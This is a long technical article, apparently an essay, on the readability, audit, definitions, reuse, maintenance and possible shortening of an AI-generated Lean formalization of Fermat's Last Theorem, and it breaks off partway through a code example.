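The missing doc string isn't a serious problem here, because the name is descriptive and the definition is short. Missing comments do more harm in proofs. The top line below comes from the Sensitivity proof-sketch that Chen and colleagues print. The middle line is the same code without its comment, and in the bottom line an invented machine-made name replaces the descriptive one:

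```
have h3 := max_degree_ge_lambda_max   -- max-degree spectral bound
have h3 := max_degree_ge_lambda_max
have h3 := aux_17_b
```

According to Claude's assessment, helper lemmas in the Fermat code have machine-generated names, so readers will often see a line like the bottom one and have to look up the lemma's statement to learn what the step does.

Much of the missing explanation may still exist. Prove2Me requires agents to upload a plain-language explanation of the idea with every proof, and every card has a description. If the agents in the Fermat run followed these rules, Anthropic could restore a lot of what it removed by publishing those texts.

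Length is harder to fix. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with two files in Mathlib itself. At 45 lines a page, the 7,300-line proof from day 10 would fill about 160 pages, more than the papers of Wiles and Taylor–Wiles together. Earlier AI systems also wrote long proofs. When one formalized the strong prime number theorem in 2025, Matthew Ballard remarked on its "monster proof bodies" and asked how much memory could be saved by training agents to abstract statements more. Abstraction would also help readers, who could see from a separately stated lemma what that part of the proof establishes.

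### Asher's audit

The project's internal documentation included a warning that the code "has not been refereed as mathematics". The closest thing to a referee's report is the audit that Asher published on 6 September, two days after the release. For each selected part of a paper, one AI agent compared the statements and constructions with the Lean source and reported matches and differences. A second agent checked this report against the paper and the code, challenging apparent mismatches and looking for declarations the first had missed. Asher's published examples include the second agent's corrections.

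Asher examined revision `aa2d8b3`, which readers can get by running `git checkout aa2d8b3` in a copy of the repository. Each comparison gives the number and page of the result in the paper, so readers can check it without trusting either agent.

The audit found that some of the code's intermediate results closely match the literature, while others cover only a special case. In other places, Asher could not establish how the Lean version corresponds to the printed one. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error in the papers or in Lean.

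This is useful evidence about the declarations Asher chose, but we can infer little from it about the thousands of others. Where Asher reports finding no theorem that connects two definitions, one could still exist in the 60,000 files. The main finding is still fairly well supported, because Claude's assessment, made before the audit, also describes the named theorems as restricted.

Agents that see both the paper and the code may also be too quick to conclude that they match. Prove2Me's read-back guards against this, because the agent that translates the Lean never sees the source. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the statement is that some distinct whole numbers greater than n and at most M multiply to n! exactly when some multiply to M!/(n!)². For n = 3 and M = 6, the number 6 alone gives 3!, and 4 × 5 gives 20 = 6!/(3!)². A mathematician would think of the two collections as complementary.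 The read-back included a note that the Lean statement doesn't require this and that it also allows n = 0. A reader of the Fermat code can have an agent translate any statement in the same way, provided the agent also gets the definitions the statement uses.

### What the code means by "modular"

`IsModular` is the definition behind the claim that the Frey curve is modular. It is built up in stages, and most of the content is in a property called `IsModularModelOfLevel`:

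| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def IsModularModelOfLevel (W : WeierstrassCurve ℤ) (N : ℕ) : Prop :=` | This defines a property of an equation W with whole-number coefficients and a level N. |
| `∃ f : CuspForm (CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma0 N) 2,` | There is a cusp form f of weight 2 and level N with the properties below. |
| `f.IsNormalizedEigenform ∧` | Its series starts with coefficient 1, and the later coefficients follow certain multiplication rules, such as a₆ = a₂a₃. |
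| `∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → W.IsGoodPrimeFor p → ¬ p ∣ N →` | The next line must hold for every prime p that doesn't divide N and at which the equation doesn't degenerate. |
| `ModularFormClass.qCoeff f p = (W.apOfModel p : ℂ)` | The p-th coefficient of f equals p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo p. |

`IsModularModel` requires this for some positive level N. A curve with rational coefficients satisfies `IsModular` if some equation for the same curve with whole-number coefficients satisfies `IsModularModel`.

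The curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15, which appears in the order-19 case of Mazur's theorem, is a good example. Counting the point at infinity, it has 3 points modulo 2, 6 modulo 3 and 3 modulo 5, so p + 1 minus the number of points is 0, −2 and 3. A cusp form of level 19 has a series that begins q − 2q³ − 2q⁴ + 3q⁵, so its coefficients at 2, 3 and 5 are also 0, −2 and 3. The Lean definition requires such a match at every prime except 19.

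Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve by three equivalent properties, none of which involves coefficients. One is the existence of a modular parametrization, which is a nonconstant map, defined over the rational numbers, from the curve X₀(N) to the elliptic curve. The level N must be the conductor, a number determined by how the elliptic curve degenerates at its bad primes. The Lean definition contains no such map and accepts any positive level.

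Number theorists know the two definitions are equivalent. A parametrization gives matching coefficients through the work of Eichler and Shimura. To get a parametrization from matching coefficients, one first builds an elliptic curve from the modular form. This curve has the same point counts as the original at all but finitely many primes, so by a theorem Gerd Faltings proved in 1983, there is a nonconstant map between the two curves that respects addition. Unless Asher missed a formal version of this argument in the code, a Lean user who has proved `IsModular` for a curve would have to formalize more mathematics to get a parametrization.

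### Congruences instead of representations

`ModularRepOfLevel` plays a similar role for the Frey curve's Galois representation modulo p. In the paper, such a representation is modular if it is isomorphic to one that comes from an eigenform, meaning a single change of coordinates turns all the matrices of one into those of the other. The Lean definition compares numbers instead of requiring an isomorphism.

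It takes a level N and a Frey package P. Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* uses this term for a counterexample to the theorem put into a standard form. The package consists of a prime p of at least 5 and nonzero whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor such that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. In addition, b is even and a leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. The definition asks for a normalized eigenform f of weight 2 and level N, a whole-number equation W of P's Frey curve, and an object 𝔪, with these properties:

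- `𝔪.IsMaximal` and `(P.p : integralClosure ℤ ℂ) ∈ 𝔪`. The coefficients of f don't have to be whole numbers, so "equal modulo p" needs a wider meaning. The type `integralClosure ℤ ℂ` consists of the algebraic integers, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. A maximal ideal 𝔪 containing p determines which algebraic integers count as zero modulo p.
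- `∃ a : integralClosure ℤ ℂ` with `(a : ℂ) = ModularFormClass.qCoeff f ℓ`. The ℓ-th coefficient of f is an algebraic integer, here called a.
- `a - ((W.apOfModel ℓ : ℤ) : integralClosure ℤ ℂ) ∈ 𝔪`. This coefficient is congruent to ℓ + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo ℓ.

The last two conditions must hold for every prime ℓ that is good for W, doesn't divide N and isn't p.

An eigenform of level 23 illustrates what 𝔪 does. Its coefficient at 2 is a root of t² + t − 1, which has no integer roots but has the roots 3 and 7 modulo 11, since 9 + 3 − 1 = 11 and 49 + 7 − 1 = 55. The choice of a maximal ideal containing 11 determines whether this coefficient reduces to 3 or 7, and determines the corresponding value of every other coefficient.

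The numbers in these congruences are traces, i.e. sums of the diagonal entries of the representation's matrices. To get from equal traces to isomorphic representations, one first uses a density theorem to extend the agreement from the primes ℓ to all the symmetries. The determinants must then agree too, because any 2×2 matrix A satisfies

det A = (tr(A)² − tr(A²)) / 2.

Dividing by 2 is possible modulo any prime other than 2. By the Brauer–Nesbitt theorem, two irreducible representations with the same traces and determinants are isomorphic.

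Asher didn't establish this step in Lean. But in the day 7 excerpt that Anthropic published, Claude goes through the argument while planning a proof and concludes that this is why the statement assumes p ≠ 2. The agents had also proved a density theorem on day 1. So the step may well be in the proof files, where an audit of selected statements could easily miss it.

### What "restricted strength" means

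According to Claude's assessment, the code proves the deep theorems in "the restricted strength this argument needs". The table compares the classical theorems with the results the code proves, as Anthropic describes them. Some of the Lean statements may be slightly more general than those descriptions, and readers can check them in PROOF-PATH.md.

| Name | Classical theorem | What the proof needs and the code proves |
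|---|---|---|
| Mazur | On any elliptic curve over the rationals, a rational point of finite order has order 1 to 10 or 12. | The Frey curve's representation modulo p is irreducible. |
| Langlands–Tunnell | An odd, irreducible representation by 2×2 complex matrices comes from a modular form if the matrices form a solvable group (one built from commutative groups). | The Frey curve's representation modulo 3 comes from a modular form if it is irreducible. |
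| Wiles | Every semistable elliptic curve over the rationals is modular. | The Frey curve is modular. |
| Ribet | Under suitable conditions, one can remove a prime from the level of a form if the representation modulo p doesn't need it. | The Frey curve's representation comes from a form of level 2. |

The difference is clearest for Mazur's theorem. According to Xena, the code develops enough of Mazur's work to conclude that no Frey curve has a point of order p for p ≥ 17. It therefore doesn't prove that other elliptic curves have no point of order 23, which also follows from Mazur's theorem.

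Fermat's Last Theorem implies that there are no Frey packages, so any statement about all of them is true, including the statement that none of their curves is modular. Given the final theorem, Lean could prove "Ribet's theorem for Frey packages" in a few lines without any number theory, though the agents couldn't do this because it would have been circular. The statements of these theorems are therefore worth little on their own, and the number theory is in their proofs. Readers can find the mathematics further down the dependency graph, in statements about objects that exist, such as Mazur's result that J̃ has only finitely many rational points.

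Definitions can also introduce restrictions. According to Claude, modularity and semistability in the code are "predicates on a chosen equation", whereas in a textbook they are properties of the curve. The equations y² = x³ + 1 and y² = x³ + 15,625 describe the same curve. Replacing x by 25x and y by 125y in the second equation, then dividing by 15,625, gives the first. Modulo 5, the first equation still defines a smooth curve, but the second becomes y² = x³, which does not. A property that depends on the equation can therefore hold for one and fail for the other. `IsModular` avoids this problem by accepting any suitable equation, but readers need to check whether other definitions do the same.

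This is why the project's internal documentation includes a warning that none of the named theorems "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". The final theorem is unaffected, but it would be wrong to cite this repository for the claim that "Ribet's theorem has been formalized in Lean". It would be accurate to cite the particular Lean statement and revision.

### Whether a checked proof must be readable

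Some people think nobody needs to read a proof once a computer has checked it. Prove2Me's design is based on a careful version of this view. Chen and colleagues argue that the agents' intermediate lemmas, which no person checks, matter only as far as they help prove the goals that people have checked. Jireh Loreaux predicted in 2023 that mathematicians would quickly accept a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because its statement is so simple, but called it "folly to think that nothing in formal verification requires human checking".

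This view is right about the truth of the theorem, but it doesn't extend to the intermediate results. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of other formal mathematics in which only about 43% of proved statements matched their intended meaning. The Fermat code may do much better, since agents reviewed one another's statements, but the audit shows why passing the kernel's check isn't enough for somebody who wants to cite an intermediate theorem.

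Buzzard's objection is about understanding. He guesses that Anthropic is unlikely to produce anything like the "dynamic document" he promised his funder. The Imperial blueprint gives an idea of what he means. One entry states in words that any counterexample leads to one whose exponent is a prime of at least 5. The entry also lists the Lean theorem (`FermatLastTheorem.of_p_ge_5`), the file that contains it, a label showing that its proof is complete, and a count of the results that use it. A reader can follow the argument in words and look at the code only where they want more detail. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* calls itself a "nonlinear document" because readers don't have to read it from beginning to end.

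Anthropic also says in its announcement that a formalized proof shouldn't replace an exposition people can understand, and it published a walk-through and HTML pages along with the code. But these are guides to a finished proof that wasn't written for human readers. They also cover the argument of the 1990s, so they don't meet Buzzard's aim of explaining the modern one.

For this theorem, unreadable code does limited harm, because anyone can learn the classical proof from Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's survey. The harm would be much greater if agents found a new argument and the only complete account of it was in stripped Lean files. The code may also help people write better explanations. In jlebar's Hacker News discussion, fspeech links to a tutorial called `flt_for_human`, which has a page on the Frey package, and says such tutorials would be hard to produce without the outline the Lean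 proof provides.

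## Reusing the results and keeping them working

Someone with their own Lean project may want just one of the 29,511 theorems, such as a fact about Tate curves. Claude lists Tate curves among the things the agents built because Mathlib lacked them.

For a prime ℓ, the ℓ-adic numbers are a number system in which two numbers are close if a high power of ℓ divides their difference. After a small extension of this system, an elliptic curve that degenerates mildly at ℓ can be described as a Tate curve. Its points are the nonzero numbers, with two treated as the same if one is the other times a power of a fixed number q. Its points of order p come from the p-th roots of 1 and of q, and q is divisible by the same power of ℓ as the curve's discriminant. If ℓ isn't p and p divides the exponent of that power, the curve's Galois representation modulo p behaves at ℓ as if the curve didn't degenerate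 there. This is why Ribet's theorem can remove the odd primes from the level of the Frey curve's modular form.

### Getting one theorem into another project

The card is easier to find in a downloaded copy than on GitHub, which can't display the whole `Theorems/` folder. `ls Theorems | grep Tate` prints the files with "Tate" in their names, though some of them will be about Tate modules, which are different objects. The fact may also have no card, because an agent that needed it only once could have proved it as a local lemma. In that case the user has to copy it out of a proof file.

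The next step is to read the definitions, because a familiar name can be misleading. Hecke operators turn modular forms of a given level into other forms of the same level, and a Hecke algebra consists of everything built from them by adding and multiplying. Some authors include the operators at primes that divide the level and others don't, but both call the result "the Hecke algebra". At level 22, for example, the space of weight 2 cusp forms is two-dimensional and comes entirely from one form of level 11. Without the operators at 2 and 11, every operator multiplies the whole space by an integer, so the algebra is the ring of integers. Including the operator U at 2, which satisfies U² + 2U + 2 = 0, gives the larger ring of numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. A theorem about one of these rings may be false for the other.

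The toolchains also have to match. Each Lean project names its version of Lean in a one-line file called `lean-toolchain`. When one project imports another, Lake compiles both with the importing project's version of Lean and a single copy of Mathlib. The Fermat files were written for Lean 4.33, so some would probably fail to compile in a project on 4.34. The user can keep the whole project on 4.33 or repair the files that fail.

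To import Anthropic's *fermats-last-theorem*, as the repository is called, the user adds a line like this to the project's `lakefile.lean`:

```
require (package name) from git "(repository address)" @ "aa2d8b3"
```

The last part fixes the revision, here the one that Asher audited, so later changes can't break anything. A Lean file can then use the theorem (the name is invented):

```
import Theorems.Thm_tate_curve_fact

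#check tate_curve_fact
#print axioms tate_curve_fact
```

The last command is worth running because it lists `sorryAx` if the user has imported only an unproved statement. If `sorryAx` is not listed, Lake has compiled the theorem and everything its proof relies on, which may be a few dozen files or a large part of the repository.

An import can also affect the user's own proofs, because the imported files may bring in instances and simp lemmas. Anthropic's generated preambles turn these off, but only inside the files that contain the preambles. Any imported instances and simp lemmas are still active in the user's files, so a call to `simp` that worked before the import may now give a different result.

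The last step is to translate the theorem into the definitions that the user's project already has, which are usually Mathlib's. For the final theorem this is easy. Mathlib's version requires a, b and c to be different from 0, while the agents' version requires them to be greater than 0. For natural numbers these conditions are equivalent, so a short bridge is enough:

```
theorem mathlib_version : FermatLastTheorem :=
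  fun n hn a b c ha hb hc =>
    fermat_last_theorem n hn a b c
      (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero ha) (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero hb)
      (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero hc)
```

Other translations are much harder. Getting from the agents' `IsModular` to a modular parametrization requires a theorem of Faltings. The theorem a user wants to reuse may also cover only Frey curves, in which case translating it won't make it apply to other curves.

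If Mathlib can already express a theorem's statement, the user can assume the theorem instead of importing its proof, as in `theorem my_result (h : FermatLastTheorem) : ...`, and refer readers to Anthropic's repository for the proof. The new project then doesn't have to compile any of the 13 million lines, but Lean no longer checks the theorem's proof and the new result together.

Anyone who copies or redistributes code should first read the licence file in the revision they use. Mathlib, the Imperial project and flt-regular all use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people copy and modify the code as long as they keep the copyright notices, include the licence and mark the files they changed. These conditions still apply to the material in the 106 adapted files that came from the two Fermat projects.

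### Why the claims about reuse differ

In September, Buzzard said that AI-made formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon". But in October, he and six other Lean experts wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that the Fermat proof is impressive but its code "probably has little ongoing value". They argue that a formal version of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable only if people use it to do more mathematics.

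The two remarks are compatible if the September one is about how well the agents built on one another's work during the run. For example, Claude had considered a statement about the coefficients of certain series a fairly large obstacle until a reviewing agent suggested a shortcut on the evening of day 10. Claude then found that the statement followed in a few lines from two lemmas the agents had already proved and a ring they had built that afternoon. The same evening, Claude replaced another hard statement with an algebraic version that relied on existing results about Tate curves. Thousands of such steps would not have fitted together if the earlier results had been unreliable or badly stated.

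Reuse was easy during the run because agents on Prove2Me import only a theorem's statement and rely on the platform's record that a proof exists. This takes one import line, however much mathematics the proof depends on. Outside projects don't have that record, so a user who wants a complete proof must also compile everything the theorem depends on. The agents also shared one toolchain and one set of definitions, whereas an outside project has its own.

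Chen and colleagues want Prove2Me to grow into a library called Formalpedia, from which anyone can import any proved statement. Contributors earn credit when other proofs import their statements, much as researchers do from citations, which gives agents a reason to state results in a form others can use. Chen and colleagues expect most of the library to consist of one-off results that don't depend on one another. They complain that existing formalizations are usually GitHub repositories of tightly interdependent theorems, from which it is hard to extract a single result, and the Fermat release fits that description.

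Even on the platform, a card can be reused only within its own environment. Prove2Me supports several environments, each with a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib, and keeps them completely separate. A card therefore always has the exact versions it needs to compile, but an agent working in a newer environment can't import it, so somebody has to submit the theorem again there.

Claude's assessment, which Anthropic quotes, lists "Duplicated, not shared" among the code's weaknesses. This applies to the local lemmas, which agents copied from file to file, but much less to the cards, which they imported. So a user is more likely to find something reusable among the 29,511 theorems than among the half a million helper results.

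The best evidence on outside reuse comes from a different project. In February 2026 a company called Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, while a human team was already working on them. Avigad and colleagues report that the team tried to clean up the AI-generated code for the 8-dimensional case, but this was more trouble than it was worth. The team threw the code away and wrote its own, still with a lot of help from AI. This is only one case, and the team wanted a polished library, which is a higher standard than getting one theorem to compile. But the Fermat code is probably harder to clean up, because it is much larger and has no comments.

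For many users, the most practical way to reuse the code may therefore be to have an agent port it. The user writes the desired statement with Mathlib's definitions and gives the agent the relevant Fermat files as a guide. Lean checks the new proof, so it doesn't matter how closely the agent follows the old one. Claude recommends a similar approach for Mathlib, with people in charge and the files used as "a worked reference rather than a copy".

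### What an upgrade breaks

Lean and Mathlib change constantly, so code that compiles now may not compile a few months later. A Mathlib contributor whose change breaks other parts of the library has to fix those parts before the change is merged, but the owners of a separate repository have to make such repairs themselves.

In the second half of August the Fermat code went through one such upgrade, from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 with the matching Mathlib. Claude's assessment gives the number of proof files that changed and the number that needed individual repair, from which the rest of this table follows:

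| Proof files | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21,891 | 74% |
| Changed without individual repair | 1,948 | 7% |
| Repaired individually | 5,672 | 19% |
| Total | 29,511 | 100% |

The 1,948 files presumably needed only changes that a script could make, such as replacing a lemma's old name with its new one. It is hard to say whether 19% is unusually high without figures from a human-written project that went through the same upgrade.

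This breakage rate is a problem even for someone who wants a single theorem. If each proof file has a 19% chance of breaking, independently of the others, a theorem whose proof relies on ten files has only about a one in eight chance of getting through such an upgrade without repairs. With fifty files, the chance is practically zero. Real breakages tend to cluster, so the true odds are somewhat better, but many interesting theorems rely on far more than fifty files.

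The preambles offer little protection here. A preamble switches off only what it lists, so a simp lemma that Mathlib added later can interfere with the proof. If Mathlib has renamed a lemma on the list, the old name may no longer exist, in which case Lean reports an error before it reaches the proof.

### Heartbeat limits

Heartbeats count memory allocations rather than seconds, so that a proof doesn't pass on a fast computer and fail on a slow one. Lean's default limit is 200,000 per declaration, and the Fermat project's default is 4 million. Roughly 11,700 files have their own settings. Some of these have no limit, and the highest limit among the rest is about 400 million. Statement files hardly need such settings because they contain no proofs, so these 11,700 are probably almost all proof files, about 40% of the total.

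An author can raise the limit for one declaration or for the rest of a file:

```
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in   -- only the next declaration
theorem hard_step : ... := ...

set_option maxHeartbeats 0           -- no limit from here on
```

Mathlib's five such lines were all of the narrow kind.

A high heartbeat limit leaves more room when a new version of Lean is slower, but it also lets an author keep a proof that relies on long automatic searches, which an upgrade can disrupt. Suppose a proof takes 3 million heartbeats, mostly because `simp` and the search for instances try many possibilities before they find one that works. If a new version of Lean tries the possibilities in a different order and needs 5 million, the proof exceeds the project's limit and fails, although every step is still correct. Under Lean's ordinary limit, the author would have had to split the proof up or name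 the right lemmas explicitly, which would have left less searching for an upgrade to disrupt.

Failures can be harder to find in proofs without a limit. If the search grows too large, Lean keeps running instead of stopping with an error message that names the declaration, so somebody has to notice that one of 60,000 files never finishes.

The limit of 4 million heartbeats is set in the project's configuration, so copying a file into another project doesn't copy the limit. A proof that needs 3 million heartbeats would time out there, even with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib.

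### Whether AI makes repair cheap

The upgrade suggests that repairs now take fairly little effort. Anthropic repaired the 5,672 files within about two weeks of the run, or more than 400 a day. It doesn't say who did the work, but it was probably Claude agents, since a small team could hardly have worked that fast by hand.

Repair also suits agents well because, in most cases, the statement stays the same, the old proof shows how the argument goes, and Lean checks whether the new version works. Many agents can work at once because each proof has its own file.

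Anthropic hasn't published the cost, but it can be roughly estimated. The original run used about 200,000 output tokens per card. If a repair takes a tenth of that, 5,672 repairs would take about 115 million output tokens, or about $6,000 at Claude Fable 5.1's list price. This estimate leaves out input tokens and the large machine needed to rebuild the project, and the real cost could easily be several times higher or lower. Although $6,000 is little compared with the cost of the original run, it is a lot for a volunteer who wants one lemma.

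This work also has to be repeated. Lean has a new release roughly every month, and this upgrade covered three. At the same rate, keeping the code up to date would take about 23,000 repairs a year, with some files breaking more than once. An agent can fix a timeout by raising the heartbeat limit, or fix a problem with `simp` by adding another line to the preamble. Lean accepts such repairs, but they leave the file just as likely to break at the next upgrade.

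Lean can't check whether a statement repaired after a Mathlib upgrade still means the same thing. Mathlib occasionally changes a definition, and a theorem that uses it may then compile with a slightly different meaning. The final theorem is safe from this because its statement is simple. Someone who relies on an intermediate result should reread its definitions after each upgrade.

### Use since the release

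As of early December 2026, no outside project is publicly known to import, extend or port the code, though a small, unannounced one would be easy to miss. In the known uses, such as Asher's audit, Ullrich's look at its performance and the `flt_for_human` tutorial, people examine the code or learn from it.

Three months is a short time for a project of this size, so the absence of users is only weak evidence that the code is unusable, though it fits what Avigad and colleagues predicted. They don't think AI authorship is the obstacle, since they name two other results from AI companies that mathematicians later built on, one on the unit distance conjecture and one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

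There is also no public report of a later upgrade by Anthropic. Other projects have reasons to move on from Lean 4.33, among them the string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits described. Anyone with a copy of the repository can see whether it has kept up:

```
git fetch
git log --oneline aa2d8b3..origin/main   -- changes since the audited revision
git show origin/main:lean-toolchain      -- current version of Lean
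```

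## Making the code smaller

A shorter version of the code would build faster and probably need fewer repairs at each upgrade. As of early December 2026, no one has publicly reported an attempt to shorten Anthropic's repository. But research on shortening other Lean proofs has moved quickly since 2025 and gives some idea of what to expect.

The table lists five kinds of change, from the most mechanical to the most mathematical:

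| Change | Main risk | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the generated preambles | An unwanted instance or simp lemma affects a proof or a statement. | Usually as an error in that file, but a changed statement may still compile |
| Move repeated lemmas into shared files | Lemmas with the same text mean different things, or imports form a loop. | As a type mismatch or an import error |
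| Use Mathlib's lemmas instead of local ones | Mathlib's version has a slightly different form. | As an error wherever a proof uses the lemma |
| Shorten individual proofs | The new proof is slower or more fragile. | As a timeout, a longer build, or a breakage at the next upgrade |
| Replace special cases with a general theorem | The general statement is false or much harder to prove. | Nobody finds a proof, or the special case doesn't follow |

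### Preambles and shared lemmas

Deleting a preamble brings back every instance and simp lemma that it switched off, so it is safer to fix the cause first. Lean can limit a simp lemma to the file that declares it:

```
@[simp] theorem some_rule ...         -- active in every file that imports this one
@[local simp] theorem some_rule ...   -- active only in this file
```

Once a lemma is local, no other file has to switch it off, but files that relied on it have to name it, as in `simp [some_rule]`. The project can do this only for its own declarations, because it doesn't control Mathlib's lemmas and instances.

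Most mistakes would be obvious, since Lean would stop with an error in the affected proof. Statement files need more care if they have such preambles too. If a different instance takes effect there, x · y could refer to a different multiplication, and the statement might still compile. A script could catch this by comparing the types of all 29,511 theorems before and after the change.

Moving a repeated lemma is simple in principle. In the earlier example, cards A and B each had their own copy of a conversion between eigenvalue labels. One copy would go into a shared file:

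```
-- Common/Eigenvalues.lean
theorem eigenvalue_labels (assumptions) : (the conversion) := (proof)

-- proof files of cards A and B
import Common.Eigenvalues
```

A script that looks for repeated lemmas should compare their types as well as their text, because the same line, such as one containing `Gamma`, can mean different things in two files. When a repeated lemma moves to a shared file, any local lemmas it uses have to move with it. If anything in the shared file depends on card A's theorem, A's proof can't import that file, because Lean rejects circular imports.

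Sharing lemmas between files also brings back the rebuilds that Chen and colleagues designed Prove2Me to avoid. If 300 files import the most repeated lemma, tidying its proof means rebuilding all 300 and every file that depends on them, unless the project uses Lean's module system.

### How much the first two steps could save

Removing all the boilerplate would cut the code from 13 million lines to about 10.5 million. The reduction from sharing lemmas is harder to estimate. According to Claude's assessment, which Anthropic quotes, about a fifth of the lines in proof files are verbatim copies, but the assessment doesn't give the total length of those files. If the statement files average 50 lines and the roughly 1,450 other files average 220, the proof files have about 11.2 million lines.

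| Assumption about the copies | Copied lines removed | Lines left |
|---|---|---|
| They are a fifth of all lines, and none are boilerplate | 2.6 million | 7.9 million |
| They are a fifth of proof-file lines, and none are boilerplate | 2.2 million | 8.3 million |
| They are a fifth of proof-file lines, and half are boilerplate | 1.1 million | 9.4 million |
| They are a fifth of proof-file lines, and all are boilerplate | none | 10.5 million |

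Heavy overlap is unlikely, because the assessment describes the copies as declarations, and a preamble consists mostly of commands. The count may also include every copy of a repeated declaration, in which case one copy of each must stay. In the worst case, each repeated declaration appears exactly twice and only half of the copied lines can be removed, which again leaves about 9.4 million lines.

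The first two steps would therefore probably leave between 8 and 9.5 million lines, still three and a half to four times as many as Mathlib has. Matching lemmas on their statements alone might save more. About 213,000 local lemmas repeat a statement word for word, and Lean requires only one proof of each statement. If each repeat were of average length, 19 lines, deleting them all would remove 4 million lines, but repeated lemmas are probably shorter than average.

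### Using what Mathlib already has

Some local lemmas probably duplicate something in Mathlib. Lean users can check this with the command `exact?`, which searches the imported files for a result that proves the current goal. Here it is on an invented lemma:

```
theorem aux_17_b (x : ℝ) : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 := by exact?
-- Lean suggests: exact sq_nonneg x
```

Every use of `aux_17_b` can then be replaced with `sq_nonneg`, and the local lemma can be deleted. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) gives AI agents a standing rule to delete any local lemma that duplicates Mathlib and use the Mathlib name instead. No one has published a count of such lemmas in the Fermat code, so the reduction could be large or small.

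The replacement isn't always this direct. If the local lemma's assumptions differ slightly from those of Mathlib's version, each use needs a small conversion.

### AI systems that shorten single proofs

Shortening a proof suits AI well because Lean can check and measure every attempt. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues trained a small language model to do this in *ProofOptimizer* (2025). A simple program first removes steps that have no effect. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round.

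Two later systems competed in the Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition to improve 60 existing proofs without changing the statements they prove. The score is the average of three percentages: the cut in length, the cut in heartbeats (Lean's measure of computation), and the share of required Lean versions on which the new proof compiles. The system in *Par for the Proof* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, spent at most $3 per proof, and scored 87.88. The system in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) ran an openly available Qwen model on four graphics processors for about two days and scored 82.18.

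| System | Test proofs | Average cut in length | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 194 from miniF2F (competition problems) | 88% | 114 became more than 10% faster |
| Gu and colleagues | 75 from PutnamBench (harder, university-level problems) | 57% | 50 became more than 10% faster |
| Gu and colleagues | 4 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 50% | speedups of 25% and 81% on two of them |
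| Rao and colleagues | 60 in the arena | 80% | 83% fewer heartbeats |
| Milikic and colleagues | 60 in the arena | about 73%, averaged with the cut in heartbeats | included in the 73% |

The model is responsible for most of these large reductions. When Gu and colleagues ran only the program that removes useless steps, the average proof shrank by 10% on miniF2F and 7% on PutnamBench. Milikic and colleagues ran sixteen mechanical clean-up passes after their model. These passes raised the score by only 0.11 points, though a model had already removed most of the obvious waste.

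Shorter proofs are usually faster to check, but not always. For example, there are two ways to prove that no square of a number up to 1,000 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The longer proof considers the three possible remainders of the number. The shorter one tells Lean to try every number, which takes two or three words but far more computation. Gu and colleagues found several proofs that had become much slower in this way. When they used the same method to reduce heartbeats instead of length, the slow proofs disappeared, and 138 of the 194 miniF2F proofs became more than 10% faster. Heartbeats would also be the better target for the Fermat code, since its build already takes almost six hours.

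Running one search with such a system for each of the repository's 29,511 cards would cost about $84,000, based on the average of $2.83 per proof that Rao and colleagues spent. They tested about 224 candidates per proof, typically in 5.7 seconds each. At that rate, the whole repository would take roughly 10,500 hours of compiling, or four and a half days with 96 candidates running at once.

But a typical proof file contains about 18 local lemmas as well as the main proof, so $3 would cover less of the work. A separate search for every theorem and local lemma would cost about $1.6 million. Removing the repeated statements first would cut this to about $1 million, because a lemma that appears 300 times would need only one search. Many short lemmas would need much less than $3.

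The Fermat code may not shrink by 80%. The arena's proofs came from five Lean repositories and PutnamBench, not from the Fermat project, and Gu and colleagues found long proofs harder to shorten. The Fermat code has more than 900 files of over 1,500 lines each.

### Reorganizing a library

All of these systems work on one proof at a time. In the arena, an entrant can't add a lemma outside the proof or import another file, so a system that finds the same argument in two proofs has to keep both copies. Much of the waste in the Fermat code is this kind of duplication.

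The best evidence on whole libraries comes from Lean Pool, the AI-maintained archive. Ilin lists five accepted changes that together removed about 114,000 lines, or 3.5% of the archive's current size. The three largest had mixed effects:

| Change | Lines removed | Build time in minutes | Peak memory in GiB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library-wide compression | 45,217 | 16.1 → 15.6 | 26.1 → 26.9 |
| Shortening by a contributor | 12,515 | 21.8 → 23.0 | 25.9 → 24.6 |
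| Reducing the cost of checking | 54,965 | 28.5 → 26.8 | 19.8 → 19.6 |

Ilin timed only one build before and one after each change, so differences of a few percent could be due to chance. Still, deleting tens of thousands of lines clearly didn't make the build much faster. Improvements aimed at particular slow proofs helped more. One project in the archive compiled 39% faster after losing 32 lines, and another compiled 21% faster after gaining 31.

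Splitting proofs into more lemmas doesn't guarantee reuse either. In two of the AI-generated libraries that Asher and Pellegrino measured, declarations used exactly once make up 51% and 61% of the text, compared with 31% in Mathlib. In the AI-generated libraries, 14 to 37% of declarations are also private, so no other file can use them, compared with at most about 4% in the human-written ones. An agent reorganizing the Fermat code would need explicit instructions to look for lemmas that several proofs can share.

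### Why shorter isn't always more readable

Here are two proofs that the sum of two even integers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha        -- a = m + m
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb        -- b = n + n
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩     -- a + b = (m + n) + (m + n)

theorem sum_even' (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) :=
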